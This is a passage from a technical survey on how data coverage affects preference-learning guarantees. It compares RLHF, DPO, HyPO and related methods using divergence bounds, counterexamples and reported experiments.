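$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Expanding the square gives $C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. A limit on the chi-squared divergence is therefore a limit on how much the reward error can grow.

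A limit on the KL divergence has no such effect, because the logarithm of the ratio grows very slowly. Suppose a policy copies the reference 99% of the time and spends the remaining 1% of its probability on a response to which the reference gives probability $e^{-500}$. Such a response is not exotic: 500 tokens with a typical probability of 37% each are enough. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-500}}+0.99\log0.99\approx4.9,$$

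or about 5 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The average ratio is about $0.01^2\times e^{500}$, which has more than 200 digits.

| Measure | Always gives a response with reference probability 0.001 | Moves 1% of its probability to a response with reference probability $e^{-500}$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Average ratio $C^\pi$ | 1,000 | $1.4\times10^{213}$ |
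| Largest ratio $C^\pi_\infty$ | 1,000 | $1.4\times10^{215}$ |

The second policy is closer to the reference by KL divergence but much further away by either ratio. However, it can do less harm than the ratio suggests. If no reward estimate is wrong by more than 4, the rare response can shift the policy's average reward by at most 1% of 4, or 0.04. The average ratio is so large because it places no limit on the size of a single error. Measures such as the coverage profile avoid this problem by counting how often a policy leaves the well-covered responses.

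Song and colleagues use a coefficient that combines KL with the largest ratio. Their local coverage condition requires

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ with average KL divergence at most }\varepsilon\text{ from }\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Global coverage requires the same of all policies, so $C_\varepsilon\le C_{\text{glo}}$. How much smaller $C_\varepsilon$ is depends on which policies the theorem allows. If it allows every distribution within 5 nats, it allows the policy in the example, and $C_\varepsilon$ is at least $0.01\,e^{500}$. $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least $e^{500}$, only a hundred times more. Averaging the divergence over prompts can remove even that difference. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, a policy could always give the $e^{-500}$ response to one of them and match the reference on the rest, for an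 average divergence of 0.5 nats. The local condition is a real improvement only when the model class contains no such policies, or when training does not reach them.

For data from the reference policy and any policy $\pi$ in the KL ball, the order is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log C^\pi\le\log C^\pi_\infty\le\log C_\varepsilon\le\log C_{\text{glo}}.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. A finite bound on any term also bounds every term to its left. The reverse does not hold, since the examples above include a small KL with a huge average ratio and a small average ratio with a much larger maximum.

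### Coverage of features

All these ratios are infinite if the policy gives a response that the data distribution never produces. Restrictions on the reward model can help. Suppose every reward is linear, $r(y)=\theta^\top\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a known vector of features and $\theta$ is unknown. The error is then linear in the features too, and the change of measure becomes

$$\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\big)^2\le\epsilon^2\;\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi,\qquad \bar\phi_\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(y)],\quad\Sigma_\mu=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

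The coefficient is small if the data vary enough in the direction of the policy's mean feature vector. Suppose half the data have features $(1,0)$ and the other half have $(0,1)$, while the policy always gives an unseen response with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The density ratio is infinite, but the feature coefficient is only 1. The error on the unseen response is the average of the errors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so it cannot exceed the root-mean-square of those two errors.

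The coefficient above is the largest possible value of $(\mathbb E_\pi[e])^2/\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]$ when errors are linear. With unrestricted errors, the maximum is the average ratio $C^\pi$, so linear coverage is never harder to satisfy. Jiang and Xie also define a version with $\mathbb E_\pi[e^2]$ in the numerator. With unrestricted errors, this version reduces to the largest ratio, which is attained by an error confined to the worst-covered response. Their remark that it, too, reduces to the average squared ratio is incorrect.

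*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* applies the same idea to policies. It assumes that the log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from the reference term and a normalizing constant. Its coverage coefficient is the smallest factor by which the data's feature covariance must be scaled up to dominate the target policy's. This coefficient is at most the largest density ratio and can be far smaller. But the paper also proves that, in the worst case, the error of any offline learner is still proportional to this coefficient divided by the number of comparisons.

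The benefit depends on the features being right. If the true reward of the unseen response depends on something that $\phi$ leaves out, the linear model's estimate of that reward can be off by any amount, even when the model fits the data perfectly.

### One policy or every policy

A bound on the error of one policy is not yet a bound on the result of training. Let $\hat J$ be the RLHF objective with the learned reward in place of the true one, let $\hat\pi$ maximize $\hat J$, and let $\pi_c$ be the comparator policy. Then

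$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi_c)-\hat J(\pi_c)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi_c)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy by the learned reward. The KL penalty cancels in the other two brackets, leaving only reward errors, so

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon\left(\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\right).$$

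The comparator's coefficient is unavoidable because data that don't cover a policy cannot help a learner match it. The learned policy's coefficient is harder to handle because $\hat\pi$ is unknown before training and the learner tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates. A guarantee stated in advance must therefore allow for the worst policy that training could return, so it replaces $C^{\hat\pi}$ with the all-policy concentrability coefficient $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^\pi$, where $\Pi$ is the class of candidate policies.

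*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a two-response example to argue that the requirement can be wasteful. Suppose the data distribution gives A with probability 99.9% and B with probability 0.1%, their true rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and $\epsilon=0.01$. The policy that always answers A has a coefficient of about 1.001, so the data determine its reward to within about 0.01. But the reward model may overrate B by as much as 0.32. If it does, B appears to be worth 0.72, and a learner that simply maximizes the learned reward always answers B and loses 0.2. The all-policy coefficient is 1,000 because of B, even though the best policy never gives that response.

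A single-policy guarantee depends on $C^{\pi_c}$ alone. In the example, it would give a loss bound of order 0.01 against the policy that answers A. Learners can achieve such guarantees through pessimism, which lowers a policy's estimated value when the data cover it poorly. The comparator does not have to be optimal. Jiang and Xie point out that if the data miss the best policy, the theorem still applies to any good policy the data cover. Song and colleagues' local condition, which requires coverage of every policy near the reference, lies between the two requirements. They use it to separate RLHF from DPO.

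### From reinforcement learning to preferences

These ideas come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed record of earlier decisions. Each choice the policy makes changes the situation, or state, in which it makes the next one. Theorists needed to know how errors estimated on the recorded states and actions would affect a policy that visits others. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace the original concentrability assumption to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos and adopt a simple form of it. This form requires the ratio between any distribution over states and actions that a policy can reach and the data distribution to be at most $C$. The number of samples their bounds require is proportional to $C$.

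They also show that something like this assumption is necessary. In their hard case, the possible decisions form a tree with $A$ branches at each of $H$ steps. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except one where the probability is slightly higher. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to $A^H$, even if the learner chooses the data distribution. Responses to a prompt form the same kind of tree, with tokens as branches and complete responses as leaves.

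Many reinforcement learning problems are easier because different paths lead back to the same states. Jiang and Xie give the example of a problem with one state and two actions. There are $2^H$ possible sequences of $H$ actions, but data from random choices cover each action with a ratio of at most 2, which is enough to evaluate any policy. In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so two responses never return to a common state once they differ, and covering every state and action amounts to covering every response. Only structure in the rewards or policies, such as shared features, can reduce the coverage needed.

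Even where states recur, comparing only whole sequences loses the advantage of per-step coverage. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) construct problems in which the density ratio is $C$ at each of $H$ steps but $C^H$ for the whole sequence. They prove that when labelers compare complete sequences, an error can remain no matter how many comparisons are collected, even if the individual steps are covered. For text, a policy that doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens in a response has a density ratio of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, on the whole response.

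The single-policy version came later. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits it to Rashidinejad and colleagues and notes that a coefficient near 1 means the data resemble an expert's. Two groups extended the requirement to preferences in 2023. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes rewards that are linear in fixed features from a pretrained model. Zhan and colleagues analyzed general classes of reward functions. Their lower bound on the error is of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ for $N$ comparisons when $N$ is large, where $C$ is the largest ratio for the optimal policy, so the single-policy requirement cannot be dropped entirely.

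### Why comparisons need coverage of differences

The change of measure above assumed a small error in the reward itself. Comparisons cannot deliver that, because they leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. What they can make small is the error in reward differences,

$$\epsilon_{\text{pair}}^2=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(e(y)-e(y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Zhu and colleagues give a two-response example of what goes wrong if a theorem ignores that comparisons depend only on feature differences. Let the features be $(1,1)$ for the first response and $(1,0)$ for the second. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so comparisons give no information about the weight on the first feature. The reward of either response depends on that weight, and the feature coefficient of a policy that gives the first response is infinite. But the choice between the responses depends only on the second weight, which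 can be estimated from the data. Subtracting the second response's features from both reduces the coefficient to 1.

For general rewards, the remedy is to measure each policy against a baseline. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward under a fixed reference distribution and define coverage by how far errors in reward differences can grow:

$$\sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}\big[(\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y'))^2\big]}}.$$

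Here $\Delta^*$ and $\Delta_r$ are reward differences under the true reward and a candidate reward $r$, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions of the two responses in a pair. The coefficient is zero if the expression is negative. If $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$, it is at most the square root of the largest ratio of the policy $\pi$ to $\mu_0$. Only $\mu_0$ then has to cover the policy, because $\mu_1$ is the baseline.

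When both responses are independent draws from $\mu$, and $\mu$ is also the baseline, the chi-squared divergence fits exactly. The density ratio minus 1 averages to zero under $\mu$, so the mean error $\bar e=\mathbb E_\mu[e]$ drops out:

$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mathbb E_\mu[e]\big|=\left|\mathbb E_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}-1\right)(e-\bar e)\right]\right|\le\epsilon_{\text{pair}}\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

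The bound is zero when the policy equals the data distribution. The baseline cancels in the difference $J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)$, so the bound on that difference keeps the same form.

It matters here that the two responses in a pair are sampled independently. Suppose instead that the responses fall into two groups, with plenty of comparisons within each group but only one comparison in a million between them. Each response is well covered, but an error in the gap between the groups affects only a millionth of the pairs, so it can be 1,000 times $\epsilon_{\text{pair}}$.

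A chain of comparisons connecting two responses can determine their reward gap, even if the data never compare the two directly. Zhu and colleagues show that when rewards are unrestricted, a connected graph of comparisons determines them up to a constant. But long chains are less reliable than direct comparisons. If the data consist of a chain of $k$ equally common comparisons, the error in the reward gap between its ends can reach $k$ times $\epsilon_{\text{pair}}$.

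### Why the reward range enters exponentially

The learner estimates the reward gap between two responses from how often labelers prefer one to the other. This estimate is unreliable when one response nearly always wins. Gaps of 4 and 5 correspond to preference probabilities of 98.2% and 99.3%, so an error of about one percentage point is enough to mistake one gap for the other. Gaps of 0 and 1 are easier to distinguish because they correspond to 50% and 73%.

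The slope of the sigmoid measures this. At a gap of $t$ it is

$$\sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{t}+e^{-t}}.$$

If all true and fitted gaps lie between $-R$ and $R$, the error in a gap is at most $\kappa=2+e^R+e^{-R}$ times the error in the preference probability. This factor is about 57 for $R=4$ and 22,000 for $R=10$.

Maximum likelihood controls the error in the probabilities. If the learner chooses from a finite class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that contains the true one, the mean squared error in the probabilities after $n$ comparisons is of order $\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Multiplying by $\kappa^2$ converts this into an error in reward differences, and the change of measure carries it over to the two policies:

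$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\big(C^{\pi_c}+C^{\hat\pi}\big)\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Coverage and the reward range multiply each other. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and increasing $R$ by 1 takes about seven times as many. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues contain the same kind of factor. Huang and colleagues have $e^{2R}$ in the error itself and call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

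That is true of lopsided comparisons, but $\kappa$ is computed as if every comparison were as lopsided as the range allows. For a single pair with gap $\Delta$, the standard error of the estimated gap after $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(\Delta)}$. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels when the responses are equally good, 5,700 when the gap is 4 and 2.2 million when it is 10. The number of labels needed still grows exponentially, but it grows like $e^{\Delta}$ for the pairs actually compared rather than like $e^{2R}$ or $e^{4R}$ for the whole dataset.

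A large gap rarely needs to be estimated this precisely, because training a policy only requires knowing that the worse response is much worse. The precision matters when the data compare two good responses only with a bad one. If A beats the bad response by 10 and B beats it by 9, their win rates are 99.995% and 99.988%. Estimating the gap between A and B to within a standard error of 0.5 would take roughly 120,000 labels for each, but only about 20 in total if labelers compared A with B directly.

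## Why offline methods need broader coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF, even though both learn from the same comparisons and, under the conditions set out earlier, have the same optimum. DPO evaluates its policy only on responses in the dataset. RLHF also samples responses from the policy during training, so its KL penalty applies to the responses the policy currently produces. If a DPO policy starts to produce responses that are not in the dataset, the loss does not reflect the change.

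### A good fit with an infinite penalty

The counterexample has one prompt and three responses. The reference policy gives positive probability to $y_1$ and $y_2$ and none to $y_3$. It also generates the data, so labelers never see $y_3$. Song and colleagues then make a generous assumption about DPO, that its implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z-r^*(y)\right)^2\right]\le\epsilon^2,$$

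where $Z$ is the normalizing constant of the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$. Comparisons alone cannot deliver this much.

Now consider the policy

$$\pi(y_1)=e^{-\epsilon/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_1),\qquad \pi(y_2)=e^{-\epsilon/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_2),\qquad \pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\epsilon/\beta}.$$

The policy's implicit reward is too low by $\epsilon$ on both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it meets the accuracy condition. The two errors cancel in every comparison, so its DPO loss equals that of $\pi^*$. But it gives $y_3$ positive probability, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite and its objective $J(\pi)=-\infty$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy outputs $y_3$ 9.5% of the time. Unlike earlier counterexamples, this one doesn't rely on arbitrarily large reward errors or on labelers who never disagree.

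The IPO version works like the earlier three-response example from Azar and colleagues, in which even an exact minimizer of the loss could give $y_3$ any probability below 1. Song and colleagues set $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)=\tfrac12$, so $y_3$ has zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the KL penalty is again infinite for any policy that can produce $y_3$. Their proof gives the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$ as $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that labelers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Counting both orders in which the data can present the pair gives $e^{(2p-1)/(2\beta)}$ instead, but the argument works with any fixed ratio.

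### The two guarantees

Global coverage rules out such policies. If no density ratio to the reference exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$ and DPO meets the accuracy condition, Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O(C_{\text{glo}}\,\epsilon).$$

The proof draws one response from $\pi^*$ and one from the DPO policy, and compares the true and implicit reward gaps between them. Replacing each sampling distribution with the reference distribution multiplies the bound on the expected squared error by up to $C_{\text{glo}}$. The two replacements together contribute $C_{\text{glo}}^2$, so taking the square root gives a bound of $\epsilon C_{\text{glo}}$. Bounding the two policies' errors separately, as in the change of measure above, gives the smaller bound $2\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{glo}}}$. For $C_{\text{glo}}=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the two bounds are 10 and 0.63.

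For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$ on every response. The RLHF policy then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The reason is that the unchanged reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty. Training therefore moves away from it only if the gain in learned reward, at most $2R'$, covers the penalty. Since the policy stays inside this KL ball, local coverage is enough:

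$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O(C_\varepsilon\,\epsilon),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model, and $C_\varepsilon$ is the local coverage coefficient, which never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$.

### How much of the separation survives

The infinite loss requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which neither a softmax nor the derivation of DPO allows. If the reference instead gives $y_3$ a tiny probability $\delta$, and the bad policy still gives it probability $q=0.095$, the extra penalty is about $\beta q\log(q/\delta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, this is only 0.11 for $\delta=10^{-6}$ but 4.7 for $\delta=e^{-500}$, a plausible value for a long response. If rewards span a range of 4, a penalty of 4.7 is worse than replacing the best response with the worst. The counterexample therefore applies to real language models in a weaker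 form, with a loss that grows with $\log(1/\delta)$.

A less-cited proposition in the same paper does not require any response to have zero probability. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, and the implicit reward is also 0 except on one response with reference probability 0.0001, where it is 10. The root-mean-square error is only 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the policy with this implicit reward gives the rare response almost every time and scores $-0.92$ on the objective, compared with 0 for the reference policy. Song and colleagues use this construction to show that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}})$, which runs in the opposite direction to the divergence in the objective, can be arbitrarily large; in this example it is about 91 nats.

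Both constructions show that a bad policy can pass the accuracy test, but not that training would find it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise this doubt about the three-response example in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The doubt is justified for the simplest kind of policy, a softmax with a separate score for each response. The DPO loss then does not depend on the score of $y_3$, so plain gradient descent never changes that score, and a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In a neural network, updates on $y_1$ and $y_2$ also change the score of $y_3$, so the theorem does not determine what training does.

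The assumption of bounded rewards also favors RLHF. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could assign $y_3$ an infinite reward. They defend the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize reward model outputs, while a policy's implicit reward has no similarly natural limit. This is a fair description of practice, but it means that the separation between RLHF and offline methods comes partly from the bound and not only from sampling. In the version with $\delta=e^{-500}$, the bad policy's implicit reward on $y_3$ is roughly 50 higher than on the other responses. Limiting implicit rewards to a range of 4 would exclude this policy without any sampling.

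Finally, the KL ball can be far too generous. For $R'=2$ and $\beta=0.1$ its radius is 40 nats. That leaves room for a policy that gives a response 5% of the time when its reference probability is about $e^{-800}$. RLHF cannot produce such a policy, because its closed form limits every density ratio to $e^{2R'/\beta}=e^{40}$. Using this limit directly gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le2\epsilon\,e^{R'/\beta}$$

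when the true rewards lie in the same range. At $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is 0.15, which is useful and requires no separate coverage assumption. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about 10 million. Bounded rewards thus give RLHF a real guarantee when the penalty is strong, but not at the values of $\beta$ that developers often use.

### Why other analyses ask more of RLHF

Huang and colleagues group PPO with DPO, saying that both lack pessimism and have guarantees that depend on coverage of every candidate policy. This requirement is demanding. Barla and colleagues observe that if the candidates include the uniform policy, the data distribution must give essentially every response positive probability.

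The two analyses measure success differently. Song and colleagues keep $\beta$ fixed and include the KL penalty in the objective, so RLHF only has to match the best policy at that $\beta$. Huang and colleagues count only the true reward and compare the learned policy with any well-covered policy. A large $\beta$ then adds a loss because it holds the learned policy near a mediocre reference. To remove this loss, $\beta$ must shrink as data accumulate, which makes the KL ball grow. For $R'=2$, its radius is 4 nats at $\beta=1$ and 400 nats at $\beta=0.01$.

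An example from Huang and colleagues makes the conflict concrete. With $n=1000$ comparisons, the reference policy gives four responses these probabilities:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrongly fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

With probability about 13%, neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in any comparison. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. It could still do well by always answering $a_0$, which has a density ratio of only 2. But at $\beta=0.05$, the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward answers $a_2$ 96% of the time and gets almost no reward. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 nearly eliminates $a_2$, but the policy then answers the worthless $a_3$ 27% of the time, because the reference policy often does.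 An intermediate $\beta$ of 0.1 reduces the loss relative to always answering $a_0$ to 0.07. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that, in general, no choice of $\beta$ avoids both errors.

Song and colleagues' theorem remains true in this example but gives RLHF no advantage. At $\beta=0.05$ the KL ball has a radius of 40 nats, and no policy over these four responses is more than 7.6 nats from the reference. The ball therefore contains every policy, so local coverage is the same as global coverage. Sampling does not help either. Huang and colleagues restrict DPO to policies that are optimal for some reward in a bounded class, so RLHF with the same fitted reward returns the same policy as DPO.

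RLHF therefore comes closer to requiring coverage of every policy as $\beta$ falls. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF needs more than coverage of the optimal policy (single-policy coverage), because a bounded KL divergence still permits huge density ratios. However, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is sufficient for the KL-penalized objective itself if the learner adds pessimism, and that it is also necessary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL regularization is strictly worse than chi-squared regularization in the worst case, but that the gap is limited when the policy class stays near the reference policy.

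### HyPO

If DPO fails because nothing limits the policy away from the data, an obvious remedy is to discard every policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues prove that DPO restricted in this way has the same type of guarantee as RLHF, with an error of order $C_\varepsilon\epsilon$. Nobody can sort through all the policies a network can represent, so they replace the limit with a penalty. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), minimizes

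$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each training step uses a batch of labeled comparisons for the first term. For the second, the current model generates responses to prompts from the dataset, and the algorithm computes the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference. The update discourages responses with a high ratio. Unlike on-policy labeling, this step requires no labels or reward model. Since $R'$ is unknown, developers must choose $\lambda$ by trial and error.

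Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using two sizes of the open model Pythia and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

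The reduction in KL is large compared with the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, where the standard deviations were 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO. For the smaller model they were about 2.5 points each, more than half the gain. Both methods used $\beta=0.05$, so the experiment does not show how much a larger $\beta$ would have improved DPO. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes through the data instead of one, HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO did.

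These results support the coverage explanation more than they support the theorem. A divergence of 49 nats implies an average density ratio of at least $e^{49}$, or about $2\times10^{21}$. $C_\varepsilon$ must be at least as large, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the trained model. HyPO's win rate also stayed below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than an implicit one. If so, coverage explains only part of RLHF's advantage.

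The results for general chat were mixed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 26.0% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before training on UltraFeedback, 28.4% after training with DPO, and 30.7% after training with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the model scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 with DPO, and 8.09 with HyPO. The chat version of HyPO also penalized length, which makes it harder to attribute the difference between the methods to the KL term. Because HyPO samples during training, one pass through the data took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

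### The curvature of the loss

HyPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether the loss itself worsens the effects of poor coverage. Their analysis focuses on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as a fitted gap between two responses moves away from its best value. If the curvature is low, the gap can be far from that value while the loss stays close to its minimum.

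Suppose a policy's expected loss is within $\eta$ of the minimum. Let $c$ be the curvature, $C$ the coverage coefficient for the benchmark policy $\pi^*$, and $R$ a bound on differences between log ratios. Their theorem states that

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\eta}{c}}+\frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\eta}{c}.$$

The proof first uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error in reward gaps on the data. It then uses coverage to bound the error on the responses of $\pi^*$. Coverage and curvature enter the last two terms only through $C/c$, so halving the curvature has the same effect on them as doubling the coverage coefficient.

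This guarantee for DPO requires coverage of only one policy, $\pi^*$, but its other assumptions keep it from contradicting Song and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues bound the log-probability of every response, so $\pi^*$ gives every response positive probability. If rewards are unrestricted and some response never appears in the data, $C$ is infinite. Covering $\pi^*$ then means covering every response, unless the policy class lets the learner infer the missing rewards from responses it has seen. The theorem also assumes that the class contains a policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair of responses.

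The curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls exponentially as the gap between winner and loser grows, while the curvature of IPO's squared loss is constant. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two losses on TL;DR with a T5 model of 770 million parameters, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the summaries with those of the initial model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. By the end of training, the average gap in log ratios was 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss. The corresponding curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0, and in the theorem this difference is equivalent to a 3,000-fold difference in coverage.

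The collapse matches the theory, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature, because the squared loss also sets a finite target for the gap and the logistic loss does not. The preference model behind the squared loss makes the probability of winning linear in the reward gap, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

### When the policy class cannot express the reward

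Song and colleagues' sufficiency theorem assumes that the implicit reward is accurate. A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent an accurate reward, even with unlimited comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the policy, among those the network can represent, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Changing those frequencies can therefore change which policy DPO learns.

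Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy class with a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^\theta,\;e^{-\theta},\;1)}{1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The reference policy is uniform ($\theta=0$) and has an average reward of 1. No density ratio exceeds 3, so global coverage holds. Policies in the class can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, and their implicit rewards have the form $(\beta\theta,-\beta\theta,0)$ up to a constant. None of these reward functions matches the true rewards.

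Suppose nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets $\theta$ close to $1/\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the policy then gives the second response, which is the best, only 9% of the time, and its average reward falls to 0.85. RLHF with the correct reward would move $\theta$ in the other direction. DPO would do the same if most comparisons were between the first two responses, and the policy's average reward would then rise to about 1.20.

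Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to reach the optimal policy. This is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which requires a small $\epsilon$ that no policy in this class can achieve. Coverage here refers to the reference policy, which covers all three responses equally, but the comparisons hardly ever include the best one. If both responses in each pair were drawn independently from the uniform reference, the best fit at $\beta=1$ would be $\theta\approx-0.43$, and the average reward would rise to 1.17. The failure in this example therefore requires both a restricted policy class and lopsided data. With unlimited data and a class that could express the true reward, even rare comparisons with the second response would be enough to correct the policy.

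The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty steers these numbers toward reward changes that would not alter the RLHF solution near the reference policy. In the example, such changes add the same amount to the first two responses. DPO can then fit the true rewards exactly as

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\right)+\left(\tfrac32,\,\tfrac32,\,0\right).$$

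The policy accounts for the first part, with $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$, and the added numbers account for the second. Because every gap now fits, the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the compared pairs connect all three responses.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO clearly helped in this test, but it also added two training parameters for every comparison, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of DPO's shortfall came from misspecification.

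## How far datasets and language models cover the space of responses

The theorems so far take density ratios as given. For real text, the size of these ratios depends on how many responses are possible, which models wrote the responses being compared, and which policy the data need to cover.

### Counting responses

The earlier count of about $10^{470}$ possible responses, which is also a lower limit on any coverage coefficient for all policies, assumed a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens. Current models allow far more. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes open Japanese models with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, trained on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. About $10^{347{,}000}$ sequences of that length are possible. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the examples in any dataset. If only two tokens made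 sense at each position, there would be $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ sensible responses of 100 tokens, while the preference data for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model contain 154,561 pairs.

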